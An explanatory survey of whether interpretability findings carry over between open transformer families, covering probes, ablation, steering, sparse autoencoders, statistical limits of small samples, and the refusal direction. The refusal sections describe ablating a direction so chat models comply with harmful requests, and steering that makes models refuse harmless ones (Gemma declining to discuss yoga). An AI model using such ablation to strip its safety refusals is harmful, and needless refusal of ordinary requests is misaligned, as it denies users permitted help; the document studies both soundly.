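# Which interpretability findings transfer across transformer model families

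## Transformers, model families and the tools used to look inside them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what it computes along the way. In large language models, researchers usually study the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text. For example, they have found a direction in the activations of chat models that is associated with refusing a request, and individual values thousands of times larger than their neighbours. Such findings usually come from one or a few models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers have to test separately whether a finding holds in another developer's models, because developers choose their own vocabularies, architectures, training data and training methods. A model family is a line of models from one developer that share most of these choices. Prominent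 families with open weights include Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google DeepMind), OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI) and GPT-OSS (OpenAI).

### The path of a token

Most modern language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text from left to right and predict what comes next. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama version, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

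A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then supplies a vector for each token. In the largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), that vector has 16,384 coordinates. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The model has 126 layers, and each consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Every block updates the vector by the same rule:

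h(i+1) = h(i) + F(norm(h(i)))

Here h(i) is the vector that enters block i, F is the block's computation and norm is a rescaling step. The block works on a rescaled copy of the vector, and the model adds the result to the unscaled original. Engineers call this layout pre-norm because the normalization comes before the block. Llama's version of norm divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates, so (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.85, 1.13). Apart from a learned scale on each coordinate, a block in a pre-norm model receives only the direction of the residual stream, not its size.

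Since every update is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus all the block outputs so far. A researcher can therefore trace part of a vector back to the block that added it. Whatever an early block adds also stays in the stream unless a later block adds its opposite.

Only the attention block moves information between tokens. It contains many attention heads working in parallel (128 per layer in the largest Llama 3). Each head multiplies the normalized vectors by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of the token itself and of each earlier token, then divides each result by the square root of the head's dimension to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and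 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head outputs the average of the tokens' values, using these weights. The weights make up the head's attention pattern, and much interpretability work consists of looking for regularities in it. A final matrix combines the outputs of all the heads into one vector of the right size for the residual stream.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the normalized vector, typically to three or four times as many coordinates, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry. Another softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

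### Five tools

Most of these findings concern directions, which are vectors in the residual stream whose presence correlates with a concept or behaviour. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how much of that direction is present in the activation.

A linear probe tests whether a concept can be read from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the vectors at some layer distinguish true statements from false ones. She runs a thousand labelled statements through the model and saves the vector h at the last token of each. She then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and tests the probe on statements she left out of the fitting. High accuracy means the information is present in a simple form. It is weak evidence that the model uses the information, since the probe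 may be detecting something that correlates with truth in her sample, such as sentence length.

Difference in means finds a direction without any fitting. The researcher averages the activations over each of two contrasting groups of inputs, then subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (3, 0). Researchers find the refusal direction this way, using requests that a chat model refuses and requests that it answers. The method picks up every systematic difference between the two groups, including unintended ones, so the result depends heavily on how well the researcher has matched them.

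Ablation removes something during a run to test whether the model needs it. For a direction u of length one, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

which subtracts from the vector whatever part of it lies along u. With u = (1, 0), the activation (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). Researchers can also ablate a whole component, for instance by replacing the output of an attention head with zeros or with its average over many texts. If a behaviour disappears, the model depended on what they removed. Any intervention of this kind can also do general damage, so a careful study ablates a random direction or head as well and compares.

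In steering, the researcher instead adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αv, and observes whether the behaviour appears in the output. A direction can pass this test but fail the ablation test, for example if the model can also produce the behaviour by other routes. The researcher chooses the multiplier α. A value that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large produces gibberish.

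A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It finds many directions at once and needs no labels. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) states the two assumptions behind SAEs, which are that networks represent concepts as directions and that they hold more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition. A dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions can in principle separate the overlapping concepts.

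In a toy example, the activation is (3, 4.5) and the dictionary has four entries, or latents: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

1. Encode: compute a score for each latent. If the encoder simply takes dot products, the scores are 3, 4.5, 5.4 and −0.3.
2. Select: keep the highest scores and set the others to zero. If the SAE may keep only one, it keeps 5.4.
3. Decode: multiply each surviving latent by its score and add up. The result is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32).

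The reconstruction differs from the original by a vector of length 0.3. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make such errors small over millions of tokens. In a real SAE, the encoder has separate weights and the numbers are far larger. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder, which is an SAE with one dictionary for two models. It has 131,072 latents and keeps about 200 of them per token. Training does not name the latents, so researchers or another language model infer a name for each from the texts on which it is active. The name remains a guess until steering or ablation confirms it.

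### How families differ

All five tools take activations as their input, and the design choices that shape those activations vary from one family to the next.

A language model's tokenizer first splits text into tokens. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English and Llama 2's average 3.17, so the tenth token of a sentence can be a different piece of text in two models even within one family. Comparisons between models have to correct for this. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, give every model the same text and split it with each family's own tokenizer, while Jiralerspong and Bricken align the two token sequences before they compare activations. Tokenizers from different developers can also come from the same source. Meta built Llama 3's from 100,000 entries of an OpenAI vocabulary plus 28,000 for other languages,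 and Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that OLMo 2 adopted the vocabulary OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Normalization differs in its placement. Walsh and colleagues moved it from the input of each block to the output in order to stabilize training, so that the update in OLMo 2 reads

h(i+1) = h(i) + norm(F(h(i)))

In this layout, the normalization's learned scale limits the size of the vector a block can add in one step, however large its raw output is, whereas a pre-norm block has no such limit. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes that OLMo 3 uses the same layout. Gemma normalizes before and after each block. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for Gemma 2's attention block, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists both normalizations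 for the current generation. Qwen3, Gemma 3 and 4, and OLMo 2 and 3 also normalize the queries and keys inside each attention head, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large.

In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward weights in a given layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active for any one token. A claim about what "the feed-forward block in layer 10" does has to be restated for such a model because two tokens in the same sentence may go through different experts.

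The attention variants affect interpretability most directly. In full attention, a token can draw on everything before it. Sliding-window layers limit it to the most recent tokens, which saves memory, and most of the newer families use both kinds of layer. In an ordinary head, the attention weights always sum to one. GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the denominator of each head's softmax, so the weights on the tokens can sum to less than one and a head can attend to almost nothing.

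Recent Qwen models depart further by replacing attention in most of their layers. Qwen's model card for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lists 32 layers, 24 of which use Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on speeding up long prompts, points out that such layers have no attention weights. Findings about attention patterns therefore do not apply to three quarters of the model's layers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes an architecture that keeps the same ratio of one full-attention layer in four.

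The main settings of five models, one from each family, are as follows. The entries for Qwen3 come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), and those for OLMo 3 come from *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Model | Tokenizer vocabulary | Normalization | Feed-forward layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 128,000 entries | before each block | dense | full |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 151,669 entries | before each block | dense, or 128 experts with 8 active | full |
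| Gemma 4 (2026) | 262,000 entries | before and after each block | dense, with one mixture-of-experts size | 5 window layers to 1 full (4 to 1 in the smallest) |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | adapted from OpenAI's cl100k | after each block | dense | 4,096-token window in 3 layers of 4 |
| GPT-OSS (2025) | 201,088 entries | before each block | 32 or 128 experts with 4 active | 128-token window and full, alternating |

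A family name is only a rough guide to these settings. Qwen's comparison tables list Llama 4 as a mixture-of-experts model, whereas Llama 3 was dense. Qwen3.5's attention layers differ more from Qwen3's than Qwen3's do from Llama 3's. A result from one generation may therefore need retesting on the next.

Training data and post-training are harder to put in a table, partly because developers disclose them unevenly. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) reports that Llama 3 was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens. Qwen reports about 36 trillion for Qwen3, in 119 languages and dialects, including synthetic textbooks and code generated by earlier Qwen models. OLMo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and other sources. OpenAI says only that it trained GPT-OSS on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science and coding, and filtered out hazardous biosecurity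 material.

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. OLMo 3's post-training consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-OSS to reason at length before answering, and separately taught it which requests to refuse. Qwen trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of the larger ones. Refusal and other assistant behaviours depend heavily on post-training, so two models with nearly identical architectures could differ in how they represent these behaviours.

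### Why the question has practical weight

Studying activations requires access to a model's weights, which researchers outside the companies that build the leading closed models don't have. Published work therefore concentrates on open models, and often on only a few of them. Sun and colleagues mainly analyze Llama and Qwen. Chen and colleagues found that earlier studies of extreme activations had examined only a handful of checkpoints, mostly from the Llama family or from a single architecture. It is harder to say how far this is true of interpretability as a whole, but readers routinely assume that results hold for models nobody has tested.

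Model compression can fail when engineers assume that a finding about one model family holds for another. To save memory, engineers often store activations as eight-bit integers, which run from −127 to 127, and choose the scale so that the largest activation still fits. If the largest value is 10,000, one step on the scale is about 79, and every activation smaller than about 39 rounds to zero. If the largest value is 100, the step is below 1 and most of the detail survives. An engineer who assumes that a new model has the same extremes as Llama can therefore choose a compression method that ruins the model, or add a safeguard that it does not need. Chen and colleagues argue that compression methods were based on assumptions about activations that came from older Llama-style models and had not been rechecked. They measured 27 checkpoints from eight newer families to find out whether those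 assumptions still held.

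## What it means for a finding to hold in another model

Chen and colleagues could run one check on 27 checkpoints because the largest number in a vector is easy to find in any model. Most interpretability findings are harder to look for in a second model. Suppose a researcher reports that head 1 in layer 3 of GPT-2 works with head 2 in layer 4 on some task. The heads with those numbers in another model may do something unrelated, so she has to decide what would count as the same pair. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding this, or for saying which other models a finding should extend to.

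### Model instances and the missing population

Trott, a cognitive scientist, calls what researchers study a model instance. It consists of an architecture, starting parameters and a training dataset, and changing any of the three gives a different instance. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting parameters (their seed) therefore produce two instances. Llama 3 and Qwen3 differ in all three.

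A psychologist who tests 200 adults can usually name the population she is studying and explain how she sampled it. Psychologists have also learned the risk of skewed samples. For a long time, cognitive scientists drew conclusions about human cognition in general from studies of mostly English speakers from Western, industrialized countries.

Interpretability researchers mostly want general conclusions, but they haven't agreed on which population of models those conclusions should cover. It could be all transformers, all transformers above a certain size, or all the models that companies will release in the next five years. Nobody has established what a representative sample of any of these would look like. Trott suggests that the answer should depend on the factors known to shape a model's internals: architecture (including size and depth), the amount and variety of training data, and the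 starting parameters.

### Five axes of correspondence

Even with a population in hand, a researcher needs a definition of "the same circuit", where a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Numbering does not provide one. Swapping two heads in a layer along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so there is no reason for a given function to end up in the same numbered head twice. Neurophysiologists have a similar problem when they compare cells across animals, and they use several criteria, such as gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five axes for language models:

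- Functional: components in both models meet the same functional definition, wherever they are. For example, both models have heads that find earlier copies of the current word.
- Developmental: the components emerge at a similar point in training, for example after about 2 billion tokens in each model.
- Positional: the components occupy a similar place. The place can be absolute (layer 3 in both) or relative, in which case layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 40 of 80.
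- Relational: the components interact with other components in the same way. For example, heads of one type always sit in the layer directly after heads of another type.
- Configurational: the components correspond to a similar geometric structure, for example when the weights of all such heads fall in one region of the space of possible weights.

Trott also predicts that the mechanisms that generalize best will operate on sequences of tokens, the units the model itself processes, and will help directly with predicting the next token. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, meet both conditions, but a circuit that researchers define by an abstract human concept may not.

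### A test on heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tried out the framework on a very simple mechanism, attention heads that attend to the previous token. He looked for them in Pythia, a suite of open English-language models built for research on training. He examined 36 instances, nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), each at 16 checkpoints saved during training.

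The texts were ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head h and every sentence of n tokens, he computed the average attention that a token gives to its predecessor:

R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

A(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j. In a four-token sentence where the three relevant weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6, so on average 60% of the head's attention goes to the previous token.

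Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training. In all four sizes, the score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in scores across all the models. In larger models, the score began to climb slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for different seeds of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes.

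The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Agreement between sizes was low, although middle layers tended to score highest and later layers scored lower on average.

The agreement on timing is real, but an R-squared of 0.95 is easier to get than it sounds, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly, even if they differ in detail. The higher peaks in larger models may also be partly an artefact of taking the maximum over more heads. Trott notes that he measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment does not establish that the heads function the same way across models.

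The positional result is more useful for comparing families. These models share a developer, tokenizer and dataset, but the heads moved between layers when only the seed changed. So if a head sits one layer higher in Qwen than in Llama, the seed alone could explain the difference. Comparisons of SAE latents need a seed baseline for the same reason.

### Objections to the framework

One of the five objections Trott considers is that interpretability only needs to describe individual models, so generalization is not a concern. He agrees that the conclusion follows but doubts that the premise describes the field, where a prominent goal has been to find universal circuits. He cites a 2020 argument by Olah and colleagues that universality determines what kind of research makes sense. If universality held strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it were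 mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

Automated tools might also make generalization unnecessary by mapping the circuits of each new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the resulting maps, and that a theory of what makes two models alike is itself a sign of scientific progress. This is a good defence of the theory, but it leaves less of a practical case for it. If retesting were easy and complete, researchers would need to extrapolate only to closed models, whose weights they cannot download.

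Trott says he chose this case study because it is easy, with a simple mechanism and nearly identical models. If generalization is a realistic aim at all, it should succeed here. Failure would therefore have been strong evidence against that aim, but the experiment's success offers little support for generalization in harder cases.

One objection is that function alone is enough to identify a circuit. Trott agrees that a functional match is probably the only strict requirement, and compares circuits to biological systems that achieve the same result in different ways. The other axes still add detail and confidence. For example, two circuits that do the same job are more plausibly the same circuit if they also emerge at the same time.

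Most developers release neither multiple seeds nor training checkpoints, so many of these comparisons are impossible. Trott thinks the available models are also not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories choose which models to build for their own commercial or research purposes. He argues that the question is still just as important, even though it is difficult to answer. Researchers can use Pythia and OLMo 2 to study questions about training, and they need only the finished weights for questions about position or connections.

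### Five strengths of claim

Comparisons between families rarely cover all of Trott's axes because few developers release checkpoints. The axes also leave out magnitude, which matters to engineers choosing a number format. A test on another developer's model can support claims of five different strengths.

Massive activations illustrate all five. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single coordinate of a token's vector that is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median coordinate.

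1. Existence: the phenomenon occurs in the other model. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-2, MPT and Falcon models.
2. Relative depth: it occurs at a similar fraction of the way through the layers. Massive activations first appear after layer 2 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and after layer 4 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, which is within the first tenth of the network each time.
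3. Size: it has a similar magnitude. The largest value was about 2,600 in Llama 2 7B, 1,300 in Llama 2 13B and 7,100 in Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, so this claim fails by a factor of more than five.
4. Function: it does the same job. Setting massive activations to zero ruined both Llama 2 7B and 13B. That result alone cannot support a claim about their function in Falcon or Phi-2.
5. Reuse: the very same component or vector works in the other model. Massive activations occupy coordinates 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B and coordinates 2100 and 4743 in Llama 2 13B, so a list of coordinates for one model is useless for the other.

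Evidence for one claim in the list does not necessarily support the claims above it. A head can do the same job at a different depth in another model, and an effect can keep its function but differ in size. Whether "massive activations are universal" is true therefore depends on which claim the writer means.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) replicated one claim from an earlier study but not another. The earlier study had reported that a language model writing poetry represents a planned word in features at the line break, before it writes the next line. In small open models, intervening on activations reproduced the original pattern of effects, but no probe recovered features for the planned word at the line break. The causal effect therefore exists in the new models, but the components to which the original study attributed it have not been found there. The replication also could not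 properly compare effect sizes, because the original study had not published its steering strengths or baseline probabilities.

Copying a vector directly from one model family to another is rarely a sensible way to reuse it, because the two residual streams may have different numbers of coordinates. Even if the numbers match, training does not give coordinate 500 the same role in both. Suppose two models are identical except that their two coordinates are swapped, so refusal lies along (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. A vector copied from one to the other fails, but swapping its coordinates gives the correct vector.

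Researchers can estimate a rule of this kind by running both models on the same prompts and fitting a linear map from one set of activations to the other. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used such maps to transfer refusal directions and two other tools between 11 models from five families. If a vector works after translation, that is evidence that the two models represent something in corresponding ways. It is weaker evidence than a vector that works when copied unchanged, because the map is fitted to the target model's activations and its success depends on the prompts used to fit it.

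### What a handful of families can show

Suppose a researcher tests for an effect in five families and finds it in all of them. She wants to know how common the exceptions might still be. Let p be the share of all families that lack the effect. If she drew her families at random and independently, the probability that all k of them show it is

(1 − p)^k

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any larger share of exceptions would have produced an unbroken run of successes less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^k = 0.05 gives

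p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For k = 5, the fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.55, so the bound is 45%. An effect found in all five families tested could still be absent from almost half of all families.

| Independent families tested, all with the effect | 95% upper bound on the share without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |

A single exception weakens the result considerably. If nine families out of ten show the effect, the upper bound rises from 26% to 39%.

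These figures are upper limits, so the true share of exceptions could be zero in every row. The calculation also assumes that the researcher knows nothing about why the effect occurs. If she can show that it results from a particular design choice, for instance by training two small models that differ only in that choice, she can predict its presence in a new family from the published architecture, which is much better than counting. Trott also recommends this direction, arguing that progress will consist in linking models' design properties to the mechanisms that emerge in them.

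### Why families are not independent

The formula requires independent draws, and model families share weights, data and sometimes each other's outputs.

Shared weights are the clearest case. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for detecting them. Each feed-forward block has thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, so two models that started from separate random parameters should not have their units in the same order. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the matched units are in the same positions, and computes how likely that much agreement would be by chance.

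Model names are an unreliable guide to whether two models share weights. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 pairs with a common ancestor. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different hybrid architecture, appears to share its embedding table and some attention matrices with Mistral 7B. The tests found no sign of common ancestry between the original Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, or between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B.

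Counting Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B as two confirmations of a finding would be careless because the models may be related, even though Mistral 7B is dense and Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at coordinate 2070 in both and inferred that Mistral AI may have fine-tuned Mixtral from Mistral 7B. Each model has 4,096 coordinates, and Mixtral has massive activations in only two of them. If all coordinates were equally likely, Mistral 7B's would match one of Mixtral's two by chance about once in 2,000 times. Llama 2 7B also has 4,096 coordinates, but its massive activations are at different ones.

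The weights support this inference. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared Mixtral's experts with Mistral 7B's feed-forward blocks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.6, while the similarity between Mixtral's experts was mostly 0.2 to 0.4. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, which were trained from scratch, the similarity between experts was close to zero.

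These numbers are roughly what we would expect if every expert began as a copy of the same block and then changed independently. In that case, a similarity of 0.6 to the original would imply a similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between experts. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) describes a standard recipe for turning a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model this way. The dense model's feed-forward block is copied into each expert, and the experts then diverge because the router sends them different tokens. *OLMoE* (2024) lists Mixtral among the models that "reportedly" used this recipe. Lo and colleagues noted that Mistral had not revealed its training method, so the evidence that Mixtral was made this way is strong but indirect.

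An effect found in Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral should therefore count as two successes instead of three, which raises the upper bound on the share of exceptions from 63% to 78%.

Shared training data makes models dependent in a looser way. Developers all draw on the public internet, so two models with separate starting parameters may still learn from many of the same pages. Evidence for the effects of this overlap comes mostly from model outputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architectures as possible causes. Its measure exaggerates the similarity because each error is the model's forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question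 would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no knowledge.

Better measures also find that different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, and also for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and likewise finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These results don't show that the models' circuits match, because two models can reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes, but they make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies are independent samples.

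How much it matters that models share training data depends on the question. The overlap matters little to a researcher who wants to know whether the next web-trained transformer will show some effect, because that model will probably share the data too. It is a serious problem for the claim that any capable language model must develop the effect, since the data could be the cause.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent because they define independence only by the random starting parameters. That definition is reasonable for tracing weights, but it can overcount independent confirmations of a finding. For example, if a small Qwen3 model and a larger one share a behaviour, the small model may have learned it from the larger one's outputs.

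Comparing models in pairs can make a small sample look large. The 11 models that Armstrong and colleagues studied form 110 ordered pairs, but each model appears in 20 of them. When the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, the intervals became two to three times wider. The 11 models are also not fully independent, because Meta built one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, by pruning another, Llama 3.1 8B.

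A family tree of models would help researchers choose distantly related ones for a test. Trott calls for a "phylogeny" that predicts which models share which mechanisms. *LLM DNA* (2025) takes a step towards this by measuring functional distances between models and building a tree from them with a method from evolutionary biology. The tree was built without release dates, but it generally matched the order in which the models were developed, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. It could help researchers choose a varied sample, but functional distance alone does not show which heads, directions or circuits two neighbouring models share.

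## The refusal direction: one vector in many chat models

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in the residual stream controls this behaviour in each of 13 open models. Other researchers have since run versions of their test on models from five developers. Whether the finding holds in those models depends largely on how one defines "single".

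### Finding and testing the direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful requests from published safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran each chat model on both sets and recorded the residual stream at the chat template tokens that follow the request. These tokens are fixed text marking where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, so the model has processed the whole request but has not started to answer.

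The researchers computed one candidate direction, a difference in means, for every combination of layer and template token. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160 candidates. They compared the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and kept the one that best reduced refusal when ablated and increased it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

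They then ablated the direction while the models answered 100 new harmful requests, to test whether the models needed it to refuse. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether the answer was safe. The models refused nearly all of these requests before the ablation and far fewer during it. They also added the direction to the activations on 100 new harmless requests, to test whether it could produce refusals by itself. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

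Passing both tests is much stronger evidence than a successful probe would be. Arditi and colleagues still describe their result as an existence proof. Their method relies on several heuristics, and they do not claim it finds the best direction or that the direction has a clear meaning.

### What the 13 models shared

The largest model in the sample was forty times the size of the smallest. For safety training, some developers had fine-tuned their models on example answers, while others had used preference optimization, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better.

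| Models | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | fine-tuning |
| Yi Chat | 6, 34 | fine-tuning |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | preference optimization |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7, 13, 70 | preference optimization |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8, 70 | preference optimization |

The same procedure found a working direction in every one of these models, so the claims that the direction exists and that it affects refusal both transferred, but the vector itself did not. Arditi and colleagues computed a new vector for each model and chose its layer and token position separately. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on three models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, and the best settings varied there too. To induce refusals, they used layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B, layer 16 in Llama 3 8B and layer 14 in Qwen 7B. They took the activations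 from the second-to-last template token in Gemma and Llama and from the last one in Qwen. A refusal direction from one family therefore has to be translated before it is useful in another, for example with the linear maps that Armstrong and colleagues fitted between models.

Arditi and colleagues count five families because they list Llama 2 and Llama 3 separately. Grouping the models by developer gives four families, and four successes out of four put an upper bound of 53% on the share of families without the effect. The result is somewhat more convincing than that figure implies because the models are varied. An explanation that depended on one model size, or on preference optimization, would have failed for at least one model in the table.

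### Many directions with similar effects

The experiments show that one direction is enough to control refusal. They do not show that it is the only one that can.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that other directions also control refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, they searched for directions with gradient-based optimization and found cones of them. A cone contains every vector built from a few basis vectors with positive weights. If a and b are the basis vectors, then a + b, 2a + b and all other such mixtures control refusal too, so the model has infinitely many refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues also warn that a researcher has to consider nonlinear effects before calling two directions separate mechanisms, because two vectors can be perpendicular in one layer and still influence each other through later computation.

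Models also refuse for different reasons, and a direction computed from harmful requests covers only some of them. Joad and colleagues collected 11 categories of refusal from four benchmarks. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern requests beyond the model's abilities, including questions that treat it as a person with a body. Two more cover incomplete or ambiguous questions, and the last covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

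The resulting directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2, most pairs overlapped considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities and unclear questions.

Joad and colleagues then steered with each direction on 100 requests that a model should decline and 100 that it should answer. They chose the requests so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. In all three models, 10 of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 85%, so steering made the models refuse more often without making them any better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The directions also affected the wording. Adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, and adding the one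 for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control knob, but the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. The steering was so strong that the models refused almost everything, which would hide most differences between the directions. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception in two families. It raised refusals only to 65% and 70% in Llama, and did not raise them in Qwen, where they stayed at 50% and 47%.

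Ablation revealed differences that steering had not. On a shared pool of refused requests, ablating one category's direction changed 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen, depending on the category. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories changed 81%, 70% and 87% respectively. The paper also reports that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves 30% to 50% of refusals in the ability and unclear-question categories. That is hard to reconcile with the shared-pool results, where ablating the core safety direction changed at most 14% of refusals.

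### Why both descriptions can be true

Several directions can produce refusal through a single control, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation is high, and the second coordinate affects only the wording of the refusal. Let the direction for unsafe requests be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for incomplete requests be (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine similarity is only 0.28, but adding ten units of either raises the first coordinate by 8, so the model refuses equally often with either direction.

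Ablation behaves differently from steering. If the activation is (5, 0), ablating either direction lowers the first coordinate only to 1.8, which may still be enough for a refusal. The average of the two directions, (0.8, 0), contains only the shared coordinate, so ablating it lowers that coordinate to 0. The experiments showed the same general pattern. Steering with different directions had similar effects, while ablating most single directions had limited effects and ablating a mixed direction had a broad one.

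Joad and colleagues used SAEs to look for the shared component. For each category, they selected the ten latents whose activity best separated refused requests from answered ones. A small set of latents recurred across the categories, and more appeared in only one or a few. Adding the average of a category's ten latent directions increased refusals much as the original direction had, while random latents had a far weaker effect.

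This evidence covers only Gemma and Llama, since Joad and colleagues found no public SAE for their Qwen model. They took the activations from the token just before the answer. The refusal may already be determined by then, which would make latents for the refusal itself more prominent than latents for the reasons behind it. The shared core plausibly explains the steering results, but activations from an earlier token might show less sharing.

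### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a request to translate a sentence that sounds threatening. Developers want to reduce over-refusal without weakening correct refusals, which would be easier if the two had different directions.

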